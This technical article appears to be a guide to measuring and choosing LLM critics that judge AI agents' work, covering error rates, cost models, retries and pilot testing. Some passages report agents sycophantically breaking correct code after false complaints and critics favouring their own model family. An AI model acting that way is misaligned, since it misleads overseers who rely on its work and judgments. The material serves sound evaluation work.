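Even the best critics often couldn't find the answer to hard questions. Almost every critic could answer the very easy ones, and the differences between critics there came from other skills, such as noticing a subtle mistake in someone else's reasoning.

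These were questions with checkable answers, not agents' logs, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. A log can contain a test result that shows whether the agent succeeded, so the critic doesn't have to solve the task itself.

### Evidence from agents

Agent strength had a similar effect on false acceptances in coding. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), three critics judged patches from 35 published configurations of mini-SWE-agent on 250 software issues. The critics saw the patches but not the logs. Even after accounting for the task, they accepted more of the failed patches from more capable agents. In a follow-up with eight configurations of another agent, OpenHands, the rank correlation between capability and false acceptance was 0.94, and J fell as capability rose.

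Labelling errors could cause part of this increase. Suppose the tests wrongly fail 3% of correct patches. About 3% of an agent's "failed" patches are then actually correct if it gets half of its tasks right, and about 21% if it gets 90% right. A perfect critic would accept these patches, so those percentages would be its measured FPR for the two agents. Human reviewers have not yet checked the patches in Li's study.

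Critics may also reject correct work more often when it comes from a weak agent. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), critics looked for the step where a run went wrong, and they flagged successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B more often than successful runs by a stronger agent. GPT-6 Luna flagged seven of Qwen3.5-9B's ten successful runs, though ten runs are too few for a reliable rate.

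The effect of difficulty is less clear. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) made requests harder by wording them more ambiguously while keeping the correct sequence of tool calls the same. As the requests became harder, six critics agreed less with a scoring program. On the hardest requests, all six scored between 77% and 82% when they had no reference answer. This measure doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections. In Li's data, a predicted link between critics' errors and a task's solvability went in opposite directions in coding and customer service.

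The best critic can also change with the type of task. Pisupati and colleagues found that on retail tasks, annotators fully agreed with 63% of Qwen3-235B's objections and 58% of those from GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning effort. On data-science tasks, they fully agreed with 43% of Qwen3-235B's objections and 60% of GPT-OSS-120B's.

### Applying old rates to a new agent

If a critic's rates are known, a team can estimate an agent's success rate as (accepted share − FPR) / J. This goes wrong if the rates came from an older version of the agent. In this invented example, the critic has the same TPR for both versions but a higher FPR for the new one:

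| | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Accepted share | Estimate using the old rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| New agent | 55% | 90% | 40% | 67.5% | 62.5% |

The agent improved by 5 points, but the accepted share rose by 7.5 points and the "corrected" estimate by 12.5. The correction made the comparison worse because dividing by the old J of 0.6 magnified the effect of the changed FPR. In Li's coding data, applying the previous version's rates increased the error of such comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase comes from sampling noise in the old rates, which the formula also magnifies.

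### Three critics in Opera

*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied critics that read an agent's log while the agent is still working. At each review, the critic either lets the agent continue or proposes a correction. Software discards some proposals, and a separate call to the critic's model checks the rest before the agent sees them. The researchers tested four agents on three sets of coding tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude or the agent's own model as the critic.

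In nearly every combination, fewer than a third of the reviews led to a proposal. On two of the three task sets, critics intervened most often on Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest agent, and far less often on Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Every agent received more interventions on DeepSWE, the hardest set. These counts don't measure how often the critics were wrong, because they don't show which proposals were justified. Even a perfect critic would intervene more on an agent that makes more mistakes.

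The critics' proposals failed for different reasons:

- Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's proposals reached the agent.
- The software discarded Claude's proposals mainly because they referred to evaluation material that the agent couldn't access.
- When the agent's own model was the critic, only a third of its proposals got through. It kept raising new issues while an earlier one was still open.

The filters hid some of these differences. With Qwen3.5-9B as the agent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the same model as critic made more than twice as many proposals per review as Claude, but a similar number reached the agent. A pipeline without such filters could behave very differently after a change of critic. Removing the model-based checks reduced Qwen3.8-27B's improvement on Terminal-Bench with GPT-5.6 Sol as critic from 7.9 to 2.6 points.

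### Critics from the agent's own model family

In Opera, a model could be a useful critic of its own work. The DeepSWE solve rates of Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each rose 6.2 points with their own criticism, at least as much as with Claude's. On the two task sets where Qwen3.5-9B could solve anything, it gained at most 2.7 points from its own criticism and at least 12.4 from GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-5.6 Sol is also much stronger, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of using a critic from a different model family.

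The clearest evidence against using a critic from the agent's own model family comes from question answering. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Critics that were better at solving the questions had a higher FPR on their own answers and their family's, but a slightly lower FPR on other families' answers. Critics also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. In the simple model above, this would correspond to a higher m, because similar models are more likely to make the same mistake.

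Solver strength may explain part of the result, because Lu and colleagues' comparison of families doesn't hold it constant. When a strong model judges its own answers, it is judging a strong solver's mistakes, which are hard for any critic to spot.

Results differ on whether, and how much, critics favour agents from their own model family. In *GAUGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored the same conversations on a seven-point scale. Opus gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for others. This could mean that Opus favours Claude agents, that GPT-5.5 marks them down, or both. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four critics favoured agents from their own family, though GPT-5 did so much less than the others. A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026)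 points out, and comparing critics on the same work avoids this problem. However, higher scores don't necessarily mean more false acceptances.

Pisupati and colleagues found no significant favouritism by critics towards their own model family in customer-service logs, and their counts of correctly located errors don't suggest any either. On runs by GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning effort correctly located 195 errors and Qwen3-235B located 105, a ratio of 1.9. On runs by Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-120B located 119 and Qwen3-235B located 77, a ratio of 1.5. If critics tended to overlook their own family's errors, the ratio would be lower on the GPT-OSS runs. It was higher, although the difference could be due to chance.

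Choosing a critic from a different family than the agent's therefore probably reduces false acceptances on questions, but nobody has shown that it does so reliably on agents' logs. The family name is also only a rough guide to how similar two critics are. In *Executable Prefix Values*, GPT-6 Luna chose the same faulty step as GPT-5.5 in 24 of 57 runs, but the same step as GPT-6.1 Sol in only 14. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often the critic accepts the agent's actual errors. A team can do this by testing critics from the agent's family and from another family on the same failed runs.

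### New versions of the critic

A newer version of a critic isn't always stricter or better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open models as reviewers of machine-learning proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 seemed stricter than Gemma 3 on a set of test proposals, but on a broader set the difference was much smaller and could have been chance. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote specific comments on each.

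If all scores shift by a similar amount, a new cut-off can correct for the shift. If the order of the items changes, the team has to score them again with the new version. If nearly all scores are the same, no cut-off will work and the team shouldn't use that version for the task. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on items of known quality can tell these cases apart. The check has to use the team's own task and prompt, because both affect the result. Mistral-Small 3.2 still separated good work from bad in code review, and rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of its scores for proposals.

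### When to measure again

A critic's rates are specific to the combination of task, agent, log format, prompt and model version used to measure them. Some changes to this combination require new labels, but for others the team can reuse the runs it has already labelled.

| What changed | What to do | New labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's model, version, prompt or cut-off, or the software that runs it | Judge the labelled logs again | No |
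| The log format, such as the length of tool results or of the agent's narrative | Rebuild the labelled logs in the new format and judge them again | No, if the full logs still exist |
| The agent's model, tools or instructions | Collect new correct and failed runs | Yes |
| The type or difficulty of the tasks | Collect new correct and failed runs | Yes |
| The definition of correct work | Relabel the runs | Yes |

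The table includes software updates and the log format because changes in software and format altered critics' verdicts in tests by Mohammadi and by Chen and colleagues. The effect of a format change is hard to predict. Rewriting closing messages changed some verdicts in Advani's test, but Li found that showing critics the agent's final message had no effect. A new prompt needs testing on the whole labelled set because a revision that fixes known errors can cause new ones in cases the critic used to judge correctly (*PromptOps*, 2026).

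### A standing set of labelled logs

A provider can update a model without notice, so a team also needs a routine check. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes one in which the critic regularly re-judges a fixed set of human-labeled items. The items and labels never change, so any lasting change in the results must come from the critic or the software that runs it. The team chooses the set before monitoring begins and doesn't use it to adjust the critic.

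For an agent pipeline, 100 correct and 100 failed logs would be a reasonable start. The team stores the critic's verdict on each log and compares later verdicts using McNemar's test, which needs at least six changes in the same direction to show a shift. If an update turned 10% of the verdicts on correct work from accept to reject, the test would detect it 94% of the time with 100 correct logs, but only 38% of the time with 50. The team should also run the unchanged critic twice at the start to see how many verdicts change by chance. Most of the logs should be ordinary runs, because constructed examples can exaggerate a shift, as may have happened with Gemma 4.

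As Li explains, a fixed set tests whether the critic is stable, not whether its verdicts on new work are right. It can't show how the critic performs on a new agent's mistakes, so the team also needs to label a small sample of recent runs, both accepted and rejected. If the results on the fixed set are stable but the estimated rates on recent runs have changed, the likely cause is a change in the agent or its tasks.

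*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a similar routine for short texts that recommend films and shows. Each week, at least three people rate about 300 texts, drawn from those the critic accepted, sent for revision or dropped, with extra weight on new titles. If the critic's agreement with people falls too far, the team adjusts its instructions and keeps the old ones so it can revert. Agreement never fell that far during the trial, but the weekly reviews still turned up recurring faults that didn't show in the agreement scores.

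## What the two errors cost in a pipeline with retries

A team that knows a critic's TPR and FPR can work out what its mistakes will cost. Let C_reject be the cost of one false rejection and C_accept the cost of one false acceptance. The expected cost of wrong verdicts per run is:

q(1 − TPR) × C_reject + (1 − q) × FPR × C_accept

Here q(1 − TPR) is the share of all runs that are correct but rejected, and (1 − q) × FPR is the share that failed but were accepted. Each cost is measured relative to the correct verdict. The cost of a false rejection is usually another run of the agent or a few minutes of a reviewer's time. The cost of a false acceptance is the harm the failed work does later, minus the cost of the retry or review that a correct rejection would have triggered.

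If 60 of an agent's 100 runs are correct and 40 are failures, the lenient critic from earlier (TPR 0.95, FPR 0.40) makes 3 false rejections and 16 false acceptances. The strict critic (TPR 0.60, FPR 0.05) makes 24 false rejections and 2 false acceptances. That is 21 more false rejections and 14 fewer false acceptances, so the strict critic is the better choice only if a false acceptance is more than 1.5 times (21/14) as bad as a false rejection.

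This break-even ratio depends on the base rate, q. For any two critics, it is q times the difference in TPR, divided by (1 − q) times the difference in FPR. Both differences are 0.35 here, so the ratio is q/(1 − q).

| Base rate (q) | Lenient: false rejections / false acceptances per 100 runs | Strict: the same | The strict critic is cheaper if a false acceptance costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
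| 30% | 1.5 / 28 | 12 / 3.5 | 0.4 false rejections |
| 60% | 3 / 16 | 24 / 2 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 4 / 8 | 32 / 1 | 4 |
| 90% | 4.5 / 4 | 36 / 0.5 | 9 |
| 95% | 4.8 / 2 | 38 / 0.3 | 19 |

Suppose a false rejection costs $4 and a false acceptance costs $40. If the agent succeeds on 60% of runs, the lenient critic's errors cost $652 per 100 runs and the strict critic's cost $176. At 95%, the lenient critic's errors cost $99 and the strict critic's cost $162. An improvement in the agent can therefore change which critic is cheaper, even if both critics' error rates stay the same. Using no critic would cost $1,600 at 60% and $200 at 95%.

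If the critic gives scores, the team can also evaluate cut-offs between the lenient and strict ones. The scoring critic from the earlier example can match the lenient critic or the strict one, and it also has a middle cut-off with a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.17. At a base rate of 60%, the middle cut-off has the lowest expected loss of the three whenever a false acceptance is between about 0.8 and 2.8 times as harmful as a false rejection.

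Some teams can't estimate how much harm either error does. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) proposes a different rule for scientific discovery, where valid solutions are rare and losing one is serious. Under this rule, a team limits the false rejection rate, for example to 5%, and chooses the critic that rejects the most failed work within that limit. The lenient critic would meet a 5% limit, but the strict one would not. A team more worried about false acceptances can cap the FPR and maximise the TPR, and with a 5% cap it would choose the strict critic.

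### One retry

The harm from a false rejection is hard to guess when the pipeline retries after a rejection, because the new attempt may succeed, fail or get rejected too. A simple model of the possible outcomes assumes that every attempt has the same chance q of being correct, regardless of earlier attempts, and that the critic's error rates stay the same.

Let a = q × TPR be the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and b = (1 − q) × FPR the chance that it has failed and is accepted. The critic rejects the attempt with probability 1 − a − b, and only then does the agent try again. If the critic also rejects the second attempt, the pipeline delivers nothing. The chances are:

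- correct work: a + (1 − a − b)a = a(2 − a − b)
- wrong work: b + (1 − a − b)b = b(2 − a − b)
- nothing: (1 − a − b)²

When 60% of attempts are correct, the lenient critic accepts correct work in 57% of attempts and incorrect work in 16%, and it rejects the remaining 27%. With one retry after a rejection, the pipeline delivers correct work in 0.57 × 1.27 = 72% of cases. The strict critic accepts correct work in 36% of attempts and incorrect work in 2%, and it rejects the remaining 62%.

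| | Correct work | Wrong work | Nothing | Agent runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 60% | 40% | 0% | 1 |
| Lenient critic, one retry | 72% | 20% | 7% | 1.27 |
| Strict critic, one retry | 58% | 3% | 38% | 1.62 |

Compared with using no critic, the lenient critic increases the amount of correct work the pipeline delivers and halves the amount of wrong work. The strict critic slightly reduces the amount of correct work, but almost everything the pipeline then delivers is correct. Leaving aside the extra agent runs, the strict critic is the better choice if delivering wrong work is more than 1.8 times as bad as delivering nothing.

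### More retries favour the strict critic

With more attempts, the strict critic catches up:

| Attempts allowed | Lenient: correct / wrong / nothing | Strict: correct / wrong / nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% / 16% / 27% | 36% / 2% / 62% |
| 2 | 72% / 20% / 7% | 58% / 3% / 38% |
| 3 | 77% / 21% / 2% | 72% / 4% / 24% |
| 4 | 78% / 22% / 1% | 81% / 4% / 15% |
| No limit | 78% / 22% / 0% | 95% / 5% / 0% |

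Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general formula. After up to N attempts, the chance of delivering correct work is:

[a / (a + b)] × [1 − (1 − a − b)^N]

The second factor is the chance that the critic accepts at least one attempt, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor is the share of accepted work that is correct. It equals 1 / (1 + (1 − q)/q × FPR/TPR) whatever N is, so with unlimited retries the critic with the lower FPR/TPR is better. That ratio is 0.42 for the lenient critic and 0.08 for the strict one, although both have the same J.

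Iyengar uses the ratio to explain when asking more critics helps. The test data contained verdicts from eight LLM judges on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, replacing one verdict with a majority of nine raised the TPR from 93.1% to 95.5% but also raised the FPR from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio got slightly worse, and the share of problems solved barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority vote lowered the FPR by a quarter and raised the TPR by 7%. This added 1.2 points to the success rate with 4 candidate answers per question and 4.8 points with 64.

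### When attempts are correlated

Real attempts at the same task are not independent, because some tasks are too hard for the agent. In Iyengar's data, Llama 3 8B solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them at least once. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

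In the most extreme case, an agent with a base rate of 60% would always succeed on 60% of its tasks and always fail on the rest. No critic could then raise the amount of correct work above 60%. With one retry, and a fresh verdict on each attempt, the outcomes would be:

| | Correct work | Wrong work | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient critic | 60% | 26% | 15% |
| Strict critic | 50% | 4% | 46% |

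Here the retry mostly gives the critic a second chance to accept failed work. Of the first attempts that the lenient critic accepts, 22% are wrong. For accepted second attempts, the share rises to 77%, because most tasks that reach a second attempt are ones the agent can't do.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports the same effect in small programming tasks. The verifier was each task's ordinary test suite, which rejected no correct solutions but passed some wrong ones. A longer test suite was used to determine which solutions were actually correct. The agent retried until a solution passed. Easy tasks needed only a few attempts, so later attempts were mostly at harder tasks, where a passing solution was more likely to be wrong.

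They also gave a correct solution 1 point, a wrong one a penalty of up to 8 points, and no solution 0. If attempts were independent, the average value of an accepted solution would be the same on every attempt, so the best policy would be either unlimited attempts or none. On real tasks, the best number was in between. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even if computing was free. These models are old, but the effect depends only on some tasks being much harder than others.

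Iyengar found a similar link between strictness and retries for a coding agent on 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified. An LLM critic estimated the probability that each patch was correct. With one run per issue, the agent solved 32.5% of the issues, but only 25.1% if the pipeline dropped patches that scored below 0.5. The critic had rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches, and the pipeline had no other attempts to choose from. The best choice was no critic for one run, a lenient cut-off for two runs and a stricter one for four or more. This comparison counts only solved issues, so it doesn't measure the benefit of keeping wrong patches out.

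The critic in that test was also more lenient on easy issues. Choosing the cut-off with one average TPR and FPR for all issues gave results 2.4 points below the best possible choice. Letting the rates vary by issue reduced that gap to 0.3 points.

### When a wrong objection damages correct work

The retry model also assumes that each attempt starts from scratch. In many pipelines, the agent instead revises its previous attempt using the critic's feedback, so a false rejection can lead it to break correct work.

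Suppose the agent gets one revision and the pipeline delivers the result without checking it again. Let u be the share of correctly rejected runs that the agent repairs, and v the share of falsely rejected runs that it breaks. The final success rate is:

q + (1 − q)(1 − FPR)u − q(1 − TPR)v

At a base rate of 60%, the lenient critic correctly rejects 24 of every 100 runs and falsely rejects 3. If the agent repairs a fraction u of the failed runs it has to revise and breaks a fraction v of the correct ones, the lenient critic adds 24u − 3v successes per 100 runs. The strict critic correctly rejects 38 runs and falsely rejects 24, so it adds 38u − 24v successes, which is better only if u is more than 1.5 times v. If u is 30% and v is 40%, the lenient critic adds 6 successes and the strict critic adds about 2.

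Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, ran a pipeline of this kind in September 2026. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made one attempt at each of 100 olympiad maths problems, three critics judged the same solutions, and Gemini revised each rejected solution once.

| Critic | TPR | FPR | Wrong answers repaired after a rejection | Correct answers broken after a rejection | Final accuracy |
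|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65% | 15% | 9 of 41 | 3 of 18 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98% | 44% | 12 of 27 | 0 of 1 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 96% | 0 of 2 | None rejected | 52% |

The first two critics had a similar J (0.51 and 0.54), but the lenient one led to a 12-point gain and the strict one to a 6-point gain. Only the 12-point gain was statistically significant, and the difference between the two gains was not. gpt-oss-20b was probably less lenient than it looks, because 16% of its reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances.

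The strict critic rejected 18 correct answers, but the agent returned the same answer in 15 of those cases. In the other three, it replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. If it had done this all 18 times, its accuracy would have dropped to 43%, well below the result without a critic. A strict critic that seems harmless with an agent that rarely changes its answers could therefore do a lot of damage with one that changes them more often.

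Other agents do give in to false objections. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes how agents damage correct work after being falsely accused of a mistake, whether the work existed before the run or the agent had just finished it. In the coding tests of *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), standard agents edited source files after more than half of the mistaken complaints and sometimes broke working code. But when told to stand firm, one model left its code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports on unfinished work. Having the agent record what it believed about its work before reading the complaint protected tested code, and the same model then attempted a fix for all 11 valid reports.

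A correct rejection doesn't guarantee a repair either. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that checked their own work in a command line. When a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time on average, but many of the errors remained. Agents that repaired these errors more often had higher final accuracy (a correlation of 0.98). The difficulty of turning feedback into repairs is also why CVE-Genie allowed only one round of feedback at the stages where its agents couldn't fix basic failures.

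### A critic that interrupts the agent

Some critics read the log after each step the agent takes and intervene if the run seems likely to fail. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, February 2026) showed that such a critic can do serious harm even if it predicts failure well.

The critic was a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, trained on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, each labeled with the final outcome of its run. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, it had an AUROC of 0.94. It intervened when it estimated a probability of failure above 60%, up to three times per run. In one version, the software undid the agent's last action and let it try again. In the other, the action stood and the agent received a warning that it might fail. The researchers tested both versions with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities rescaled to be less overconfident.

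The table gives the success rates of three agents without the critic, and the lowest and highest rates among the four set-ups that use it. HotPotQA contains questions that require several facts, GAIA contains research tasks for an assistant with tools, and ALFWorld simulates household chores.

| Tasks | Agent | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen3-8B | 57% | 50% to 55% |
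| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70% | 67% to 70% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% | 35% to 39% |
| GAIA | Qwen3-8B | 19% | 9% to 15% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34% | 23% to 31% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 47% | 12% to 17% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 6% | 7% to 9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 15% | 13% to 16% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16% | 15% to 17% |

In the paper's main example, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on HotPotQA from 64% to 38%. No setup improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA.

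In every run that the critic spoiled, the agent would have succeeded almost immediately, but the critic intervened in the first two steps. In one, the question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic's objection led it to search. The search triggered more objections, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of MiniMax's HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3% to 46%.

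Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's reaction to interruptions matters more than the critic's accuracy. Several of their tests support this. A 14-billion-parameter critic predicted failure no better than the small one. Replacing the generic warning with a fuller explanation helped Qwen3-8B a little but reduced MiniMax's success rate from 37% to 25%. Even a perfect critic, intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail, would have added just 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA.

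But the critic's operating point was also poor, which the AUROC doesn't show. In one set of 100 HotPotQA runs with Qwen3-8B, the critic intervened three times in each of 78 runs, although only 42 runs would have failed without it. So it must have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 runs that would have succeeded, which means its TPR was at most 38%. Raising the cut-off to 70% reduced the damage, but Qwen3-8B still scored about 3 points lower with the critic than without it.

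### When intervention helps

To decide whether to use a critic that intervenes, a team can run the same tasks with and without it. Let p be the share of runs that fail without the critic. Let r be the share of those failing runs that the critic rescues, and d the share of the succeeding runs that it breaks. The critic adds p × r successes and removes (1 − p) × d, so the success rate changes by:

p × r − (1 − p) × d

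This is positive when p × r + p × d > d, or:

p > d / (r + d)

Intervention helps only if the agent's failure rate exceeds d/(r + d), where r is the fraction of failing runs that the critic rescues and d is the fraction of succeeding runs that it breaks. If r and d are equal, the agent has to fail more than half the time.

For a critic that judges finished work and asks for one revision, r = (1 − FPR)u and d = (1 − TPR)v, where u and v are the repair and damage shares defined above.

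The condition also explains results from revision loops. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen et al., 2025), GPT-4o gave up to five rounds of criticism on Qwen2.5-Coder's solutions to short exercises from MBPP+ and much harder competition problems from CodeContests.

| | MBPP+ | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate before criticism (p) | 22% | 92% |
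| Failed programs repaired (r) | 20% | 8% |
| Correct programs broken (d) | 10% | 31% |
| Threshold, d/(r + d) | 33% | 80% |
| Change in success rate | −3.2 points | +4.6 points |

On CodeContests, the criticism repaired a smaller share of failed programs and broke a larger share of correct ones than on MBPP+. It still raised the success rate because there were so few correct programs to break. Xie and colleagues also trained a critic by rewarding it when the revised program was correct. That critic broke only 3% of the correct MBPP+ programs and improved the results on both benchmarks.

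### The ALFWorld pilot

Vasudev and colleagues used the condition to predict whether their critic would help Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld. In a 50-task pilot, the agent failed 89% of the time without the critic. The critic rescued about 12% of the failing runs and broke about 56% of the succeeding ones, so the threshold failure rate was 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The agent's failure rate was higher, so they expected a gain. On all 202 tasks, the best setup raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

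The prediction was right, but it rested on few runs. The percentages are consistent with 150 pilot runs, three per task, of which 16 succeeded without the critic. If so, the critic would have broken 9 of those 16 and rescued 16 of the other 134, a difference that could easily be due to chance (McNemar's test, p = 0.23). The pilot is also compatible with the critic rescuing only 7.5% of failing runs, which would have put the threshold at 88%, almost the same as the failure rate.

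The paper recommends a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the critic under the same conditions, to count the runs the critic rescues and the runs it breaks. A team should turn the critic on only if the failure rate is above the threshold by a safety margin. On the pilot tasks, the failure rate is above the threshold if the critic rescued more runs than it broke. The threshold becomes useful when the failure rate changes. For example, with the ALFWorld values of r and d, the critic would lower an agent's success rate by 5 points if the agent failed only 75% of the time without it.

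Such forecasts are risky, however, because r and d also include ordinary variation between runs. If an agent has a 60% chance of success on every task and the critic does nothing, a second set of runs would still appear to rescue 60% of the first set's failures and break 40% of its successes. Some of the 56% in the ALFWorld pilot may be runs that the agent would have failed on a second try anyway. A team can measure this variation by running the agent twice without the critic. Another reason for caution is that the paper's totals for HotPotQA and GAIA list more rescued runs than broken ones for Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.7, which doesn't fit the lower success rates in its main results.

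A 50-task pilot can detect a large loss but not a small gain. If a critic broke 15 runs and rescued 2, the net loss would be 26 points, with a p-value of 0.002. A gain of 2.8 points would be only one or two tasks, too few to distinguish from chance. The pilot is therefore most useful for deciding when not to intervene.

### Critics that choose among finished runs

A pipeline can have the agent attempt a task several times and let the critic choose the best result, instead of correcting the agent during a run. The critic then can't disrupt the agent, because it judges only finished runs. In the HotPotQA tests, a perfect choice between two finished runs would have added 7 to 11 points, compared with 4 to 8 for perfect intervention.

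Wang, Chen and colleagues tested a real critic of this kind in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (March 2026). They built it for OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, by training a 4-billion-parameter model on about 150,000 pieces of work from real use. They knew how much of the agent's code survived in the final version for only 4% of these. The model also learned to predict signs of trouble that OpenAI's o3 had marked in the logs of all of them, such as too little testing or a misunderstood request.

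The researchers then collected eight runs for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. They measured the critic on the 148 issues where some runs succeeded and others failed, since which run the critic picks makes no difference on the rest.

| Policy | Change in success rate | Runs used per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one of the eight runs at random | 57.9% (baseline) | 8 |
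| Pick the run with the highest score | +15.9 points | 8 |
| Accept the first run that scores above 0.5 | +17.7 points | 1.35 |

Wang and colleagues call the last policy early stopping. The agent finishes each run, and the pipeline stops making new attempts once the critic accepts one. This is the retry model above, with up to eight attempts and no feedback to the agent.

These gains would be smaller in most pipelines. Across all 500 issues, picking the highest-scoring run would add about 5 points. The average of 1.35 runs also leaves out issues that neither agent ever solved, where a good critic would reject all eight runs. Much of the gain probably came from telling the two agents apart, since the critic added only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus when it chose among four runs by the same agent.

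The result for early stopping is also hard to interpret. A version of the critic trained only on benchmark runs did worse than chance at choosing among the eight runs (45.6% against 57.9%), yet it seemed to gain 12.9 points from early stopping. Something other than the critic's ability to recognise good runs may have contributed to that gain. The 45.6% also shows that, although choosing among finished runs leaves correct runs intact, a bad critic can still pick a failed run over a correct one.

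When attempts are expensive, stopping at the first accepted run is usually better than making a fixed number of attempts. In Iyengar's tests on competition programming problems, stopping early matched the success rate of a fixed number of attempts while using 5% to 25% less of the budget. Spending the savings on unsolved problems raised the success rate by 0.6 points.

### Selecting a critic, in order

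A team can combine these calculations with the earlier measurements in four steps.

1. Label. The team defines correct work, labels finished runs by the agent that the critic will judge, and splits them into a development set and a test set. It estimates the base rate separately.

2. Measure. The team tunes each candidate on the development set and measures its TPR and FPR, with confidence intervals, on the test set. It can drop any critic whose J is close to 0, but should keep both strict and lenient candidates until it has priced the errors.

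3. Price. The team writes down what each error costs, ideally before it sees the results, and what happens after a rejection. It then calculates the cost of each candidate at the agent's base rate, using the retry model if rejections lead to new attempts. It repeats the calculation with the ends of the confidence intervals. Suppose that the lenient and strict critics' rates came from 100 correct and 100 failed test runs, and that the base rate is 60%. If a false acceptance costs ten times as much as a false rejection, the strict critic is cheaper throughout the intervals. If it costs only twice as much, either critic could be cheaper, and the team needs more labelled runs or can choose for another reason, such as speed.

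4. Pilot. The team runs 50 to 100 new tasks with and without the chosen critic, using the same retries and feedback as the real pipeline. It counts the rescued runs, the broken runs, the wrong work delivered and the tasks that ended with nothing. If the critic breaks more runs than it rescues, the team can stop sending its feedback to the agent and use its verdicts only to choose among finished runs or to flag work for a person.
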